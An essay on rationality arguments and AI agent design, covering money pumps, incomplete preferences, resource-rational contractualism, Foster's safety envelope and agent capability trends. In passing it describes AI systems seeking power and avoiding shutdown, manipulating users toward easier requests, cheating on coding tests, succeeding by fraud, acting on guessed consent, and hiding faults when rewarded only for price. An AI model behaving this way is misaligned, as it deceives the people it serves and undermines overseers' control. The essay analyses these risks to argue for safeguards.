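The usual defence of expected utility as a norm is that a trader can lead anyone who violates it into a sure loss. Suppose a man prefers a flat to a cottage, the cottage to a houseboat, and the houseboat to the flat. If he starts with the flat, he will pay $100 to swap it for the houseboat, another $100 to swap that for the cottage, and $100 more to get the flat back. He then has the same flat and $300 less. Philosophers call this a money pump.

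A person with preferential gaps needn't have circular preferences, but a trader may still be able to exploit her. Suppose she owns a cottage with a sound roof and can't rank it against a flat in town. She also can't rank the flat against the same cottage with a leaking roof, though she prefers the sound roof to the leaking one. A trader offers her the flat for her cottage, and she may accept, since she doesn't consider the flat worse. The trader then damages the roof and offers the cottage back for the flat. She may accept again, which would leave her with her original cottage, now with a leaking roof.

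As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recount, Gustafsson used a money pump to argue that rational agents must rank every pair of options, and used that conclusion to defend the other conditions behind expected utility. Thornley replied that an agent can avoid the loss by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down. The woman gave up the sound cottage when she took the flat, so she should refuse the leaking cottage. Petersen developed this into a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

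Under this rule, the woman's history affects her choices. A neighbour with the same tastes who had always lived in the flat could accept the leaking cottage, while she must refuse it. This conflicts with a principle that Gustafsson's argument relies on, that options no longer available shouldn't influence a choice. The reply seems stronger than the principle, because remembering what she gave up is a sensible way to avoid a loss. But the agent needs enough memory to follow the rule.

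Avoiding every money pump by maximising perfectly can also take too much computing power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Camara that, for many utility functions, no agent can make the choices the theory requires in a reasonable time. The agent can either maximise approximately and sometimes violate the theory's conditions, or satisfy the conditions and no longer come close to the best result by its original utility function. If few traders are looking to exploit the agent, an occasional bad trade may do less harm than poor results everywhere else.

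The coherence argument also does not show that a machine must maximise the reward its designers wrote down. Even if every rational agent had to maximise some utility function, it could be a different one. An agent that never does anything, for example, maximises a utility function that values inaction above everything else.

### Agents that don't compare every outcome

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think designers are free to build AI systems with incomplete preferences. One reason is faithfulness, since a machine that ranks all outcomes may push people toward ones they haven't decided they prefer. The other is safety, because for many goals a maximiser has an incentive to gain power and avoid being shut down.

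One suggestion is that AI systems should work like tools, which do a bounded job and have no aims beyond it. This is difficult to achieve with a general assistant. Suppose it earns 0.9 points on average for an easy request and 0.5 for a hard one. If it maximises its total points, it has an incentive to persuade users to replace hard requests with easy ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' solution is an agent that compares outcomes only when they involve the same requests at the same times. It would try to do well on each request but have no preference about which requests people make, so it would have no steady tendency to influence them. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such agents at scale. The agent would still optimise within each request, so a badly written reward for coding could lead it to cheat on the tests. The researchers' reasons for leaving gaps in its preferences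 would apply equally to a machine with unlimited computing power.

### Approximating an agreement

Other researchers apply the study of human limits to machines more directly. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from contractualism, which holds that people with different values should do what they would agree to under fair conditions. Finding that agreement takes time and information, so people often rely on rules and precedents instead. Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems do the same, choosing the method m that maximises

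E[ Π Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ) ]

where xₘ is the arrangement that the method produces, Δuᵢ is what person i gains from it, and C is the cost of using the method. The symbol Π means that the gains are multiplied together. The formula makes sense only for arrangements in which nobody loses, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

Suppose we score a method by multiplying the gains it gives two people, then subtracting 0.1 for applying a rule or 2 for simulating a negotiation. In an ordinary case, both methods give each person a gain of 1, so the rule scores 0.9 and the negotiation −1. In an unusual case, the rule still scores 0.9, but the negotiation finds gains of 3 and 4 and scores 10. The machine should therefore simulate a negotiation only when it expects a case to be unusual.

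However, this choice depends on arbitrary units. If we measure one person's gains in units ten times as large, so that their numbers shrink to a tenth, the negotiation in the unusual case nets −0.8 and the rule nets 0, so the machine should follow the rule. The product of gains comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, which uses it only to rank arrangements, so the units don't matter there. They do matter once we subtract a cost from the product.

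Levine and colleagues tested language models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody can reach. Following the usual rule was the right answer in the easy half, but in the hard half breaking it would benefit everyone, including the person it protected. When prompted to follow rules, the models gave short responses and had low accuracy on the hard cases. They were almost perfectly accurate when prompted to simulate a negotiation, but their responses were the longest. When told to choose between these methods first, they mostly used rules on easy cases and simulated negotiation more often on hard ones.

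The results show that models can adjust their effort to a case when prompted. The results are weak evidence that the models' moral judgements were good, because Levine and colleagues labelled the cases themselves and based the correct answers on what an ideal negotiation would produce, so the negotiation prompt contained the method for finding them.

Under the proposal, machines should maximise within their limits, which implies thinking longer as computing gets cheaper. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. Police who arrive at a New Year's Eve party may not know that every neighbour has agreed to the noise, so they can reasonably enforce the ban. A machine that knew about the agreement could justify an exception. People need a crude rule here because their information is limited, so a better-informed machine has less reason to copy them.

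Rules save effort, but they can also make an agent's behaviour easier to check. Anyone with the access log can check whether an agent opened a protected file, but it is much harder to check the agent's prediction that the owner would have agreed. An agent that opens files whenever it is at least 95 per cent sure of the owner's consent could be wrong as often as one time in 20, and more often if it is overconfident. These are reasons to make even a very powerful machine ask first.

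### Judging software by Simon's standard

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) uses Simon's idea to define when a software agent works correctly. An ordinary program is correct if it produces the right output for each input. An agent that makes its own plans has no predefined right outputs, and it may fail for reasons it could not have foreseen. Foster suggests judging its decisions relative to the information, time and resources it had. One test he proposes is whether its results exceed a "good enough" threshold, given its resources.

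This is a reasonable way to judge an agent, but an agent can pass without aiming for "good enough". Like a satisficer's threshold, the test sets no upper limit, so a maximiser that succeeded by fraud could pass it.

Foster deals with harm separately, through a "safety envelope", the set of states the agent must never leave. Nobody can inspect every plan the agent might make, so he recommends that a small, trusted mechanism outside the agent block unsafe actions. For example, a bank could refuse any payment above a fixed amount. The limit would work whether the agent maximised or satisficed, and the bank would not need to know how much computing power the agent had.

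Setting the threshold requires knowing what an agent with given resources should be able to achieve. Foster lists the formal theory of this standard as a topic for future research.

### How machines' limits differ from people's

Such a threshold is harder to set for machines than for people because machines' abilities change so quickly. An adult's memory and speed of thought usually change little in a few months. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share its agents completed without help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so these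 increases do not measure capability alone.

Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. A threshold that was demanding in March could therefore be lax by October without developers noticing.

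Developers also choose many of a machine's limits, so they have to justify them in a way that nobody has to justify the capacity of a human brain. Suppose a company lets its model reason for only one minute per question. If the purpose is to save money, the company has to show that the saving justifies the worse answers. If the purpose is to stop the model from finding ways to cheat, the danger of cheating justifies the limit, and the company should keep it even if computing becomes free.

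Human restraint may also have less to do with limited thinking than the argument from people assumes. An estate agent who tells buyers about a fault in the roof has probably thought of hiding it. He may think hiding it is wrong, or worry about a lawsuit, his licence or his reputation. With more time and a faster computer, he would probably find better buyers and still tell them about the roof. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people act on values and on the obligations of their roles, such as parent or worker, which a ranking of options alone leaves out. If a designer gave a machine the estate agent's limited ability to search but rewarded it only for the price, the machine would lack his reasons for being honest.

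Some institutions rely on human limits. Foster points out that services designed for people may assume that requests arrive at human speed. A complaints office can investigate every letter when each one takes an hour to write, but not when an agent sends 10,000 a day. The office could solve this by accepting only a few complaints a day from each sender, without changing how the agent makes decisions.
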